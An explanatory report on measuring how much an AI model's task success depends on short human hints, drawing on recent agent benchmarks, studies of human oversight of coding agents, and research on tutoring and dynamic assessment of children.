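# Measuring how much a model's success depends on small human hints

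## What the gap between hinted and unhinted success is

The hint gap measures how much an AI model gains from a small amount of human help. A tester gives the model the same tasks with and without a short piece of advice from a person, then compares the two success rates. The idea comes from education, where researchers measured learners by how much help they needed. It matters for AI because models now work for long stretches with occasional input from a person, and the finished work rarely shows how much it depended on that input.

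In an imaginary test, a model working alone repairs 40 of 100 broken programs. A programmer then writes one sentence of advice for each program, and the model starts afresh with that sentence added to its instructions. This time it repairs 55. The gap is 15 repairs, but the programmer's advice may have contributed more or fewer than that.

### The terms

A hint is a short piece of help that a person gives before or during a task and that leaves most of the work to the model. For example, "The supplier changed its date format in March" is a hint, but the corrected code is not. The unhinted baseline is the model's success rate on the same tasks with no hint and a stated limit on attempts and computing time. In the example it is 40%, with one attempt per program. The hint gap is the success rate with the hint minus the unhinted baseline, in percentage points, so here it is 55 − 40 = 15. It is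 easy to confuse with the relative improvement, which is 37.5%. People hope to use the gap to learn about hint dependence, the general property of relying on human help to succeed, but the gap is a measurement from only one test.

Many of these systems are agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent works through a task in many steps, and a person can give a hint before any of them. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a budget.

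The harness matters because it also contains text written by humans. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles from a web forum using two harnesses, one of which put a prompt of roughly 7,500 characters that the researchers could not control before every puzzle. So a model that succeeds "alone" has succeeded without the hint, not without any human contribution, and its baseline applies only to the harness in which it was measured.

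Some researchers use "hint" differently. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), it means a cue that the experimenter plants in a question to see whether the model reports using it.

### Where the 15 extra repairs came from

The programmer's hint may have supplied information that the model lacked. For example, a model that sees only the code cannot work out a supplier's new date format. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) tests a similar case. A model manages two simulated workers in Cairo by chat, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds and two working shifts to deliver as many USB desk lamps as it can. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.0 lamp per trial. It averaged 9.2 when given a one-page note from an imaginary previous manager, which covered where to buy parts and named an electrician who could wire them. This is a difference in lamps rather than a hint gap in percentage points, but the comparison has the same form.

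Even there, the note combined facts with advice about mistakes that Sol had made in an earlier version of the simulator, and Ahmed and Khalil revised the note twice with Sol as the agent. Claude Opus 5.5 gained much less from it, going from 2.2 lamps to 4.6. Ahmed and Khalil warn that the note may suit Sol better than other agents. If so, the size of a gap depends on how well a hint fits a model as well as on how much the model needs help.

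A hint may instead release an ability that the model already had. "Read the error log before you edit anything" contains no information about the program. If the model reliably repairs the code with that hint and not without it, then it already had the skill but approached the task badly. *Hint Tuning* (2026) interprets its own results this way. Its model solved between 36% and 50% of problems with no hint and another 23–33% with a few pieces of worked reasoning, which the paper takes as a sign of latent capabilities. That inference seems too quick, because worked reasoning can contain part of the solution, so the success may come as much from the hint as from the model's existing ability. The reminder about the error log is a cleaner test because it gives away none of the solution.

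Alternatively, the hint may have done very little, and the model would have found the 15 repairs with more attempts. Suppose the unaided model has a one in five chance of repairing each of those programs per attempt. Five attempts at each would repair about ten of the 15, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. The baseline would then rise from 40 to about 50 without any hints, provided that automatic tests or some other check could identify the successful attempts. Longer thinking can have a similar effect. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 40.86 to 51.60 on research projects with little human guidance.

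How to save the programmer's time depends on why hinted runs succeed more often. If the hints supply missing facts, the model will fail those repairs without the programmer, unless somebody writes the facts down where the model can find them. If a reminder to read the log is enough, one permanent line in the harness can replace the programmer. If the model only needed more tries, a larger computing budget will do. The gap is 15 points in every case, and a real set of 15 extra tasks probably contains some of each kind.

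### Four groups of tasks

So far the example has assumed that the hints only ever helped. Once the model has tried each program both ways, every program falls into one of four groups: solved alone and again with the hint, solved only with the hint, never solved, or solved alone but failed with the hint. The two success rates are then sums over these groups:

- success with the hint = solved both ways + solved only with the hint
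- success alone = solved both ways + solved alone but failed with the hint

The gap is the number of tasks the model solved with the hint minus the number it solved without it. Tasks solved both ways cancel out, which leaves the number solved only with the hint minus the number solved only without it. Very different results can therefore produce the same gap. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without the hint and 55 with it, the gap is 15 percentage points, but the model could have gained 15 tasks and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 15.

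| Solved alone and with the hint | Solved only with the hint (gained) | Never solved | Solved alone, failed with the hint (lost) | Hint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 15 |
| 35 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

In the bottom row, the model failed with hints at half of the repairs it could make without them. Someone who saw only the two success rates would conclude that the hints helped and would miss these failures.

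Well-meant hints can lower a model's score. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes a task in which an agent had to retrieve six facts from a database and was given hints about the database's layout. With the hints, the average score across all models rose slightly, from 5.84 to 7.33 out of 30, but the model with the best overall record, a version of Qwen3, did worse. The failure analysis found that models with the hints seemed to follow what they took to be the database's conventions over the literal wording of the instructions, which made capitalization errors much more common. They also stopped the useful practice of sampling the data to test their assumptions.

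*Hint Tuning* found that, for 68–75% of problems, giving a model a longer stretch of worked reasoning did not steadily improve the result. A model that had succeeded with a shorter stretch could fail with a longer one.

A change in accuracy can hide the effect of a wrong hint. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested two search agents on about 100 questions. A correct hint raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron. A hint that named a wrong answer lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy only to 26% and raised Nemotron's to 19%, though with so few questions the six-point rise may be chance. Yet Nemotron also gave the suggested wrong answer 18 percentage points more often than it did without the hint, which a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would have missed, concluding that the wrong hint was harmless or even useful.

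A gap of zero is ambiguous in the same way. *Sanzaru* (2026), a test in which teams of three agents must work out how to pass information to one another, offered hints at three levels of detail, and none of them improved the success of GPT-5.6 Luna. The hints may have had no effect, or they may have made some episodes succeed and as many others fail. The overall success rate would be the same in either case.

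Sorting tasks into groups is the natural remedy, but a single pair of runs sorts them only roughly. Sharma and colleagues ran their puzzles with and without hints written by the puzzles' creators. On the roughly 40 puzzles that had hints, the hints raised accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The result for the other 200 or so puzzles is more useful, because they had no hints and the prompt was identical in both runs. Accuracy on these changed by at most 1.4 points, which gives the noise floor, the change in score from simply running the same test again. Even so, between 9 and 13 of these puzzles went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right.

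That is about 5% in each direction. At the same rate, five of the 100 imaginary programs would look "gained" and five "lost" even without a hint. A tester who counts 20 gained and 5 lost might therefore have found 15 real gains and no real losses. To know which programs the hint actually spoiled, the tester has to run each one several times with and without the hint.

### Steering and checking

Human oversight of an AI system includes two easily confused jobs, steering and checking. Steering means giving the system direction or information before or during its work, while checking means inspecting the finished work and accepting, correcting or rejecting it. A hint is a form of steering. Suppose the programmer in the example also reads every repair and rejects 30 of the 45 that do not work. The users of those programs are much better off, but the hint gap is still 15 points because rejecting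 bad repairs does not increase the number that work.

Steering is a large part of what people do with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). In Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy, the most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which are effectively hints. Claude did the classifying in both studies, so the percentages are estimates.

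Checking is under strain, and machines now do part of it. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure should be treated with some caution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reading the output is not enough by itself, because AI systems make errors in patterns that such review does not reliably catch, and that people need to supervise agents while they run.

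The hint gap can measure only part of what human oversight contributes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that a test of oversight should cover whether people detect problems, how good their interventions are, how much time and mental effort these take, and how well the work recovers. The hint gap bears only on the quality of interventions, and only for help that the tester has prepared or prompted. In real work, a person must first notice that the agent needs a hint. Still, testers can measure success rates with and without help, and there is demand for such numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for instance, proposes public measures of how well people oversee the actions of AI agents.

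The demand comes from a change in how much people intervene relative to how much agents do. In the Claude Code sessions, each human prompt set off about ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than a hundred. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. On Anthropic's API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of agents' tool calls in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users, which suggests that they had replaced step-by-step approval with occasional steering rather than simply stopped paying attention. If so, more of human oversight's contribution now comes from a small number of well-timed remarks.

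Anthropic's workforce is an extreme case, and perhaps an early one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to find out which human remarks its agents can do without.

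*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends relaxing the requirement for approval as agents demonstrate reliability. It is therefore important to know how much human help an agent had when it demonstrated that reliability. Suppose the model in the example is put into service because of its record of 55 repairs in 100, and its owner moves the programmer to other work. If the model achieved that record with the programmer's hints and nothing has replaced them, the owner should expect 40 repairs in 100.

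## How tutoring research measures a learner by the help needed

Psychologists compared what people can do with and without help long before anyone tried it on language models. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky objected to tests that recorded only what children could do alone. In his best-known example, two children working alone both solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. An adult then gives them harder problems with slight help, such as the opening step of a solution or a leading question. With that help, one child solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other gets no further than those meant for nine-year-olds. An ordinary test would give both children the same score, but Vygotsky argued that they were at different stages of development.

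Vygotsky named the distance between a child's unaided and aided levels the zone of proximal development. Here it is four years for one child and one year for the other. The zone is a hint gap measured in years. Vygotsky took a wide zone as a sign of coming growth, because he expected children to do alone before long what they could already do with help. The owner of an AI model with a wide gap has reason to worry that the model will fail when the help stops. Both views can be right, because a child usually keeps something of what the help taught, while a model may keep nothing.

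### Scaffolding and its removal

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the word "scaffolding" for this kind of help in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976). They watched a tutor work with thirty children aged three to five, one at a time, as each child built a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let the children do as much as they could and stepped in when they got stuck. She might simplify the task, point out a feature that mattered, show how two blocks fitted together or keep a child interested. She spent much of her effort with the three-year-olds keeping them at the task, while the five-year-olds mostly needed her to confirm or correct what they had built.

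Teachers are supposed to withdraw their help, known as scaffolding, as the learner improves. Special education has unusually explicit rules for this. Under the system of least prompts, a teacher gives an instruction, such as to sit down, and waits. If the pupil does nothing or does the wrong thing, the teacher repeats the instruction with the pupil's name, then points at the chair, and finally guides the pupil into it by the shoulders. The pupil earns a reward for sitting down at any level, including the last. Most-to-least prompting starts with physical guidance and ends with the instruction alone. The teacher moves to a weaker prompt once the pupil has met a standard, such as three days without an error.

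These are teaching methods rather than tests. Physical guidance will get almost any pupil into the chair, so the teacher learns little from whether the pupil sits and more from how strong a prompt the pupil needed.

In one variant, simultaneous prompting, the teacher gives the prompt together with every instruction, so the pupil never gets a chance to respond alone during lessons. A long run of correct responses could then mean that the pupil has learned the skill, or only that the prompt works. To find out, the teacher begins each day with a short probe without prompts, and stops the lessons once the pupil passes the probes. Testers of AI could copy this method, since many AI agents work in a harness that contains standing advice for every task. Testers can't tell from these agents' successes whether they still need the advice, so they have to remove it for a while and check.

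### A graduated-prompt test, step by step

Dynamic assessment is the general name for tests that include help. For example, three children might fail a question about the area of a circle. The first made a slip, and corrects it when the tester mentions that there is a mistake somewhere. The second understands area but has forgotten the formula, and gets the answer with a formula sheet. The third has never met multiplication, and can't answer with either kind of help. An ordinary test gives all three children zero, while a dynamic test separates the child who only needed a reminder to look again from the one who needed a fact and the one neither kind of help was enough for. A tester might want to make the same distinctions when a model fails to repair a program.

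Some dynamic tests put a lesson between two ordinary tests. Others give help within each problem, and graduated prompting is the most standardized of these. As a tutorial by Binger (2019) describes it, the tester fixes the order of the prompts in advance, from least to most help, measures how much support the child needs, and tracks how that changes across similar tasks. The idea of giving children only as much help as they need to reach a solution goes back at least to the psychologist Otto Selz, who wrote about training them this way in 1935. *Dynamic assessment* (Campione and Brown, 1985) presented an approach of this kind to testing how children learn, and graduated prompting is still associated with Campione and Brown.

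Suppose a tester shows a child the series 3, 20, 5, 18, 7, 16, 9 and asks for the next number. The tester offers no help until the child has answered wrongly or given up. The prompts then come one at a time, with a new try after each:

1. "Look at the whole series again before you answer."
2. "There may be more than one pattern here."
3. "Read only every other number, starting with the 3."
4. "Those numbers go up by two. What do the rest do?"
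5. "The rest go down by two, so the next number is 14."

The score is the number of prompts the child hears before giving the right answer. A child who solves the problem alone scores zero, and a score of five means that the tester had to give the answer. Prompt 1 contains no information about the series, while prompt 4 contains about half of the solution. Every child hears the same words in the same order. A good tutor would adapt the script to each child and might well teach more that way, but the count would then depend partly on the tutor.

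After several such problems, the child gets transfer tasks, which show whether they can use the lesson elsewhere without help. An easy task has the same structure with new numbers. A harder one might interleave three series, so that a child who had only memorized "read every other number" would fail. Some versions of the test also offer prompts on the transfer tasks and count them separately.

The total number of prompts can mislead. Here are invented results for two children on four problems of the same kind:

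| Problem | Ana's prompts | Ben's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

Ben needed most of the solution at the start but no help by the third problem, while Ana kept needing a little help. If both children now faced a transfer task alone, Ben would be more likely to succeed. The tester tracks how the help each child needs changes from task to task because the totals don't show this difference.

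Even a falling hint count can have several causes. A child might do well because she already knows a lot of arithmetic, because she is generally able, or because she learns quickly from instruction. Ferrara (1987), in *Learning Mathematics in the Zone of Proximal Development*, tried to separate these influences on how young children respond to their first mathematics lessons. AI testing has a similar problem, since a model may need few hints on a set of tasks because its training included similar ones.

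### Whether help needed predicts later performance

If the amount of help measures something real, it should predict how children do later on their own. It should also improve on the prediction from an ordinary test, which is much easier to give. *The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* (Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs, 2008) reviewed 24 studies of this question. Separately, dynamic and ordinary tests correlated about equally well with later achievement. But in regressions that included both, dynamic scores explained some of the differences in children's achievement that ordinary scores did not, in areas including mathematics, reading and writing. Dynamic tests also predicted achievement better when the help did not depend on the child's response, which is some evidence for using a fixed script rather than an improvised conversation.

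The extra information is usually modest. In a systematic review of dynamic tests of reading, Dixon reports that they typically explained a further 1–9% of the variance in outcomes such as reading fluency. Results for reading comprehension varied more, with tests of how well children learn to use the meaningful parts of words explaining between 4% and 33.4%, and one test of decoding, or turning letters into sounds, explaining 1%. None of the studies directly examined whether the tests work for children from varied cultural and linguistic backgrounds, even though fairness to those children is one of the main arguments for dynamic testing.

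Tutoring software made the same measurement possible on a larger scale because it can log every hint and attempt. *Addressing the Assessment Challenge with an Online System that Tutors as It Assesses* (Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, 2009) used records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, to predict students' scores on the Massachusetts state test. A model that used only the students' interactions with the tutor, such as how much help they needed, predicted the scores better than one that used only whether their answers were right. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to learn from hint counts.

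*Using ITS Generated Data to Predict Standardized Test Scores* reports on a smaller group, 117 middle school students who used ASSISTments during the 2010–11 school year. Their earlier results on the state test explained 38% of the variance in their new scores. Adding the average of the student's current class raised this to 50%. Models that included the percentage of hints, the average number of attempts and the percentage of correct answers reached 57%. This is seven percentage points more than the better of the two simple models, but the gain cannot be attributed to hints alone because the same models also included attempts and correct answers.

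For AI, the comparable test would be whether the hint gap improves a forecast that already uses the unhinted baseline. Suppose two models each repair 40 of 100 programs alone, and hints raise one model's score by 15 points and the other's by 5. If the two models do equally well in later unsupervised work, the money spent on writing hints did not improve the forecast of that work.

*Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) notes that the limited use of dynamic testing in schools is often attributed to the time and labour it takes, and explores a shortened test that keeps only the training stage. The tests have also been better at prediction than at showing teachers what to do. Some researchers tried to train the thinking skills that the tests had identified as weak. Where those skills improved in the laboratory, the improvement tended not to carry over to the classroom.

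### Students who take too many hints or too few

A count of hints measures how much help a learner needs only to the extent that the hints taken match the hints needed. They match fairly closely when a tester gives prompts only after the learner fails. But tutoring software often lets students ask for hints whenever they like, and the final hint commonly gives the answer.

In *Limitations of Student Control* (2000), Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger studied how students used such hints in a geometry tutor. Many students who asked for help went quickly through the series to the last hint and spent little time on those that explained the reasoning. Students also avoided help that they needed, making repeated errors on a step without opening a hint. So a count of hints can overstate the help needed by a student who clicks five times to reach the answer when one hint might have been enough,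 and understate it for a student who guesses until the software accepts an answer. Counting attempts as well as hints identifies some of the guessers.

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Ryan Baker and colleagues used "gaming the system" to mean getting right answers by exploiting the software's help and feedback instead of working through the problem. Gaming was much more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour they observed. How often students gamed the system was about as closely related to their final test scores as their prior knowledge was. This is a correlation, and struggling students may be more tempted to game the system, but students who gamed often still scored lower after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge.

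### A trial that gave students AI help and then withdrew it

The clearest experiment on removing help studied human learners helped by an AI, the reverse of the roles in this report. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school.

About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Some also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor,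 which used the same model but was given correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

The following scores, out of 100, are based on estimates in Bastani and colleagues' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each program's score is the average for students without AI plus the program's estimated effect.

| Condition | Practice, with any help | Difference from no AI | Exam, without help | Difference from no AI |
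|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | – | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +13.7 | 26.7 | −5.4 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +36.1 | 31.7 | −0.4 |

Compared with students without AI, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

When the help went away, the students lost the boost from it, and the GPT Base group also did worse than if it had never had the program. Measuring the gap during practice can help predict the lost boost, but it could not have predicted the further loss. Anyone using the gap to predict that loss would have picked the wrong program, since GPT Tutor had by far the larger gap and did no detectable harm.

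Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. GPT Base might have misled students with wrong answers, or students might have used it as a crutch and not engaged with the problems. When the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It helped students much less during practice on the problems it tended to get wrong. But its logical errors, which were by far the more common kind, made no clear difference on the matching exam problems. If those errors had misled students, the harm should have been greatest on those exam problems, so the crutch is the better explanation.

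The students did not notice the harm. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. A survey of how useful students found the help would therefore not have revealed the harm.

The study covered only one school and one subject, and the exam came directly after practice. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, notes that AI chatbots were a novelty at the time and that the researchers measured only short-term outcomes. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions.

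A larger trial has since tried to get students to learn from AI help instead of relying on it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee used a mathematics platform with or without an AI tutor designed to avoid direct answers. Some students also had to solve three problems in a row before they could move on, because the researchers expected that a student who relied too heavily on the tutor would get stuck on the next problem. About a week later, every student took a short test on the topic they had practised and on one they had not.

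The three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who reached three correct answers in a row in the opening practice exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on the later test. Among students under the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the test question for that exercise than those without it, though the difference was only marginally significant. The two groups scored about the same on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, which makes it less likely that the AI group was simply better at mathematics. Oreopoulos and colleagues also suggest that GPT Tutor brought no gain in the Turkish trial because students may have lost interest once they realized it would not give them answers.

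A streak of successes during practice was weak evidence about performance a week later, even in a program built to make students think. The same caution applies to an AI agent that has done well for a month with a person available to help.

### Where a model differs from a student

A child who gets a hint one day may not need it the next, but a language model normally keeps nothing from a hint after the session ends. This is because its weights, the numbers that training sets and that its behaviour depends on, normally stay fixed while people use it. The hint carries over only if somebody trains the model on the session or the system saves the hint in a memory that the model can read later.

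This undermines Vygotsky's forecast. He could expect a child to soon solve alone a task the child now solved with help, but a fixed model that needs a hint today will need it again next month. If a tester started a new session for every problem, the number of prompts the model needed would, like Ana's, vary without any reason to expect a decline. Peng Cui and Mrinmaya Sachan have applied the zone of proximal development to language models, and its three categories transfer well: tasks a model solves alone, tasks it solves with help and tasks it cannot solve either way. But the expectation that tasks will move from one category to the next does not transfer unless someone changes the model or what it can read.

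Because a model's weights are fixed, hints in one session also can't make it worse at solving problems in a fresh session, the way GPT Base harmed students. In that respect, the experiment is cleaner with a model than with a child. A child who has heard a hint can't be retested as if they hadn't, which is why Bastani and colleagues needed separate classes and matched problems. A tester can run the same model on the same problem with and without the hint, as many times as the budget allows.

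Within a single session, a model is more like a student, because the text it reads before each new answer usually still includes its earlier attempts and all the hints so far. If it succeeds after prompt 3, it has also had prompts 1 and 2 and its own failed answers, so its success doesn't show that prompt 3 alone would have been enough.

The difference shrinks further once a system has a memory. In the simulated lamp business described earlier, a one-page note from a previous manager greatly improved GPT-6.1 Sol's results. An agent that could write such a note for itself after a person's hint would be able to use the hint in later tasks, even though its weights had not changed. Developers can also train a later version of a model on sessions in which people gave hints. Vygotsky's optimism then becomes reasonable again, though it applies to the system as a whole or to the next version of the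 model. Memory also makes it harder to know whether a baseline is unhinted, because the agent's notes may already contain earlier hints.

When the tester decides which hints to give, a model can't click through hints to the answer as some students did. A similar habit could appear in an agent that can ask people for help. An agent that asks too readily would look more dependent than it is, and one that repeats the same mistake without ever asking would look like the students who avoided hints.

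### Which methods carry over

The hint ladder used with models is nearly the same as the fixed series of prompts used in tests for children. It has the same purpose, because two models can be compared only if they get the same help in the same order. The last rung needs the most care, since a model that succeeds after being given the answer, such as that the next number is 14, has shown only that it can copy.

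Giving hints only after a failure transfers less well to testing models. It prevents testers from helping where no help was needed, but the hint also comes with a second attempt, and some of the successes would have come from the second attempt alone. A child who hears "look again" may be benefiting mainly from another look. Testers can check for this by allowing a second attempt without a hint on some failed tasks.

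The method also misses any harm that hints do, because a learner who succeeds alone never gets one. Suppose the programmer's hints would let the imaginary model that repairs 40 of 100 programs by itself repair 20 of the 60 it failed, but would make it fail 5 of the 40 it got right. If the tester gives hints only after failures, the total rises to 60 and the hint gap is 20 points. If the tester gives a hint with every program from the start, the total is 55 and the gap is 15 points.

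The more useful figure depends on how people will help in practice. If the programmer's advice will stay in the agent's instructions permanently, it will also reach programs the agent could have repaired without it, and 55 is the better estimate. If the programmer will give advice only after a repair fails, 60 is closer, but somebody will then have to check the repairs to find the failures. A tester who already knows the right answers doesn't have to do that extra work.

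The later test without help is the most informative part of the procedure for an agent that keeps notes, but for a fixed model with no memory it only measures the baseline again. Suppose the programmer gives hints for a month and then leaves the agent alone with 100 new programs of similar difficulty, only some of which involve the supplier whose date format changed. If the agent improves only on that supplier's programs, it has saved a fact. If it also improves on the rest, it may have kept a working habit, such as reading the error log before editing. If it still repairs only 40 programs, the programmer will have to keep giving the same hints.

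## Choosing tasks and writing hints of graded strength

Before giving any hints, the tester has to decide which tasks to use, what kind of help to offer, how strong each hint should be and when to give it. These decisions can change the gap between success rates with and without hints as much as swapping one model for another, so the tester should write them down before collecting any results.

### Choosing the tasks

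The tester starts with more tasks than the test needs and runs the model on each of them several times without hints. If the model solves a task in ten out of ten attempts, no hint can raise its score there. If it fails all ten and would also fail with the strongest hint, testing the task further uses up runs without adding information. Most of the useful tasks are ones the model solves in perhaps one to nine attempts out of ten.

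The tester should keep a few tasks that the model always solves, because if the model fails one of them with a hint, the hint probably caused the failure. The tester should drop a task that the model never solves alone only if the strongest hint doesn't help either, because the aim is to find tasks that the model can solve only after a one-sentence hint.

Hints can make a test useful even when it is far too hard for the models taking it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested seven weak models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Scores that low are mostly luck, so the models were very hard to rank. When each model could read part of a worked solution, one attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without help. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) had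 earlier used hints similarly, adding more and more of them to problems that most models failed to create easier tiers.

The attempts used to choose the tasks shouldn't also serve as the baseline. Suppose the tester keeps only the programs that a model failed to repair on its first attempt, and the model has a 20% chance of repairing each one on any attempt. On the second attempt, it will repair about 20% of them without a hint. A tester who assumed a baseline of zero would credit those 20 percentage points to the hint. The tester can avoid this mistake by measuring the baseline with new unhinted runs on the chosen tasks.

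The model should not have seen the answers either. If it has memorized a solution, it will succeed with or without help, or the hint may just remind it which problem this is. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took their software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro because leading models had memorized many problems in the better-known SWE-bench Verified. In another version of the paper, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues add that they collapsed the code's change history because an agent could have looked up the answer there. The simplest protection is to use problems newer than the model's training data, or to write new ones.

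Finally, the results must be easy to check, or the tester ends up measuring the grader instead of the model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a short script can mark them. But automatic checks can still pass wrong answers. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, the model must write a query that returns the right records. Elfeki and colleagues excluded any task whose correct query returns nothing, because any wrong query that also returned nothing would have passed.

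### Missing facts and missing ideas

A hint can supply a missing fact, such as a supplier's new date format, or an idea that the model could have found by itself, such as factoring an expression. To tell them apart, the tester can ask whether a very capable outsider with the same files and tools, and plenty of time, could work out what the hint says. If not, the hint supplies a missing fact.

A better model may find a missing idea on its own, so a gap caused by missing ideas can shrink as models improve. But if the agent needs a number that only a manager knows and nobody has written down, it has to ask, however capable it is.

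HiL-Bench tests what agents do about missing facts. It starts from 300 software and database tasks that leading models could already do, and hides three to five necessary pieces of information, called blockers, in each. For example, one database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". About 42% of the 1,131 blockers are missing values like this one, 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, and 22% are instructions that contradict each other.

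The rules for blockers are useful for writing hints of this kind. Each blocker needs a single exact answer that appears nowhere else in the task, and one blocker's answer must not reveal another's. The agent must also be unable to guess the answer, so Elfeki and colleagues rule out common defaults that an experienced developer would guess, such as three retries or port 8080.

The agent can get the missing information through a tool called ask_human. Despite the name, a language model answers the questions. The model compares each question with a list of blockers that people prepared. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Every agent that asks about the same blocker therefore gets the same hint, which a live expert could hardly guarantee. In a comparison with human judgments, the tool rejected about 9% of valid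 questions, so it may cause a small part of any agent's failures.

An agent could get all the answers by asking about everything, which would waste a real person's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

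Suppose an agent resolves four of a task's five blockers, so its recall is 80%. If it asked five questions and four were relevant, its precision and Ask-F1 are also 80%. If it asked fifty questions and four were relevant, precision falls to 8% and Ask-F1 to about 14.5%.

A task entered the benchmark only if its pass rate was at most 5% without the tool and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the missing information at the start. A model passed a task if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks with full information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, having resolved just 14% of the blockers. On the software tasks, no model in the main comparison passed more than 9.4% when it had to ask, compared with 67–85% with full information.

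Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33, while GPT-5.4, one of the original models, scored 9.67. The scores are unlabeled, but GPT-5.4's matches its earlier pass rate for the two kinds of task combined. Failing to ask seems to have been a weakness of one generation of models more than a lasting limit on agents.

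Giving the model all the facts at the start raises success from about 5% to about 90%, a hint gap of 85 points. This gap is almost no evidence about the model, because the designers selected tasks that would produce it. If 20 of a tester's 100 tasks were like this, they would add 17 points to the overall gap, so the gap for missing facts is best reported separately from the gap for missing ideas. The difference between success with full information and success when the agent has to ask for it is more informative about the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, this difference was 51 points on the database tasks, and most of the loss probably came from blockers that the agent never asked about.

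### Writing the ladder

Ideas are easier to reveal gradually than facts. Several research groups have had models write graded hints from a known solution, and a person can do the same. The instructions in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) call for three levels. The weakest hint points to the key concept, the middle one gives more direction on the method, and the strongest gives substantial guidance but leaves the student to complete the solution. Each level builds on the one before, and none may reveal the final answer.

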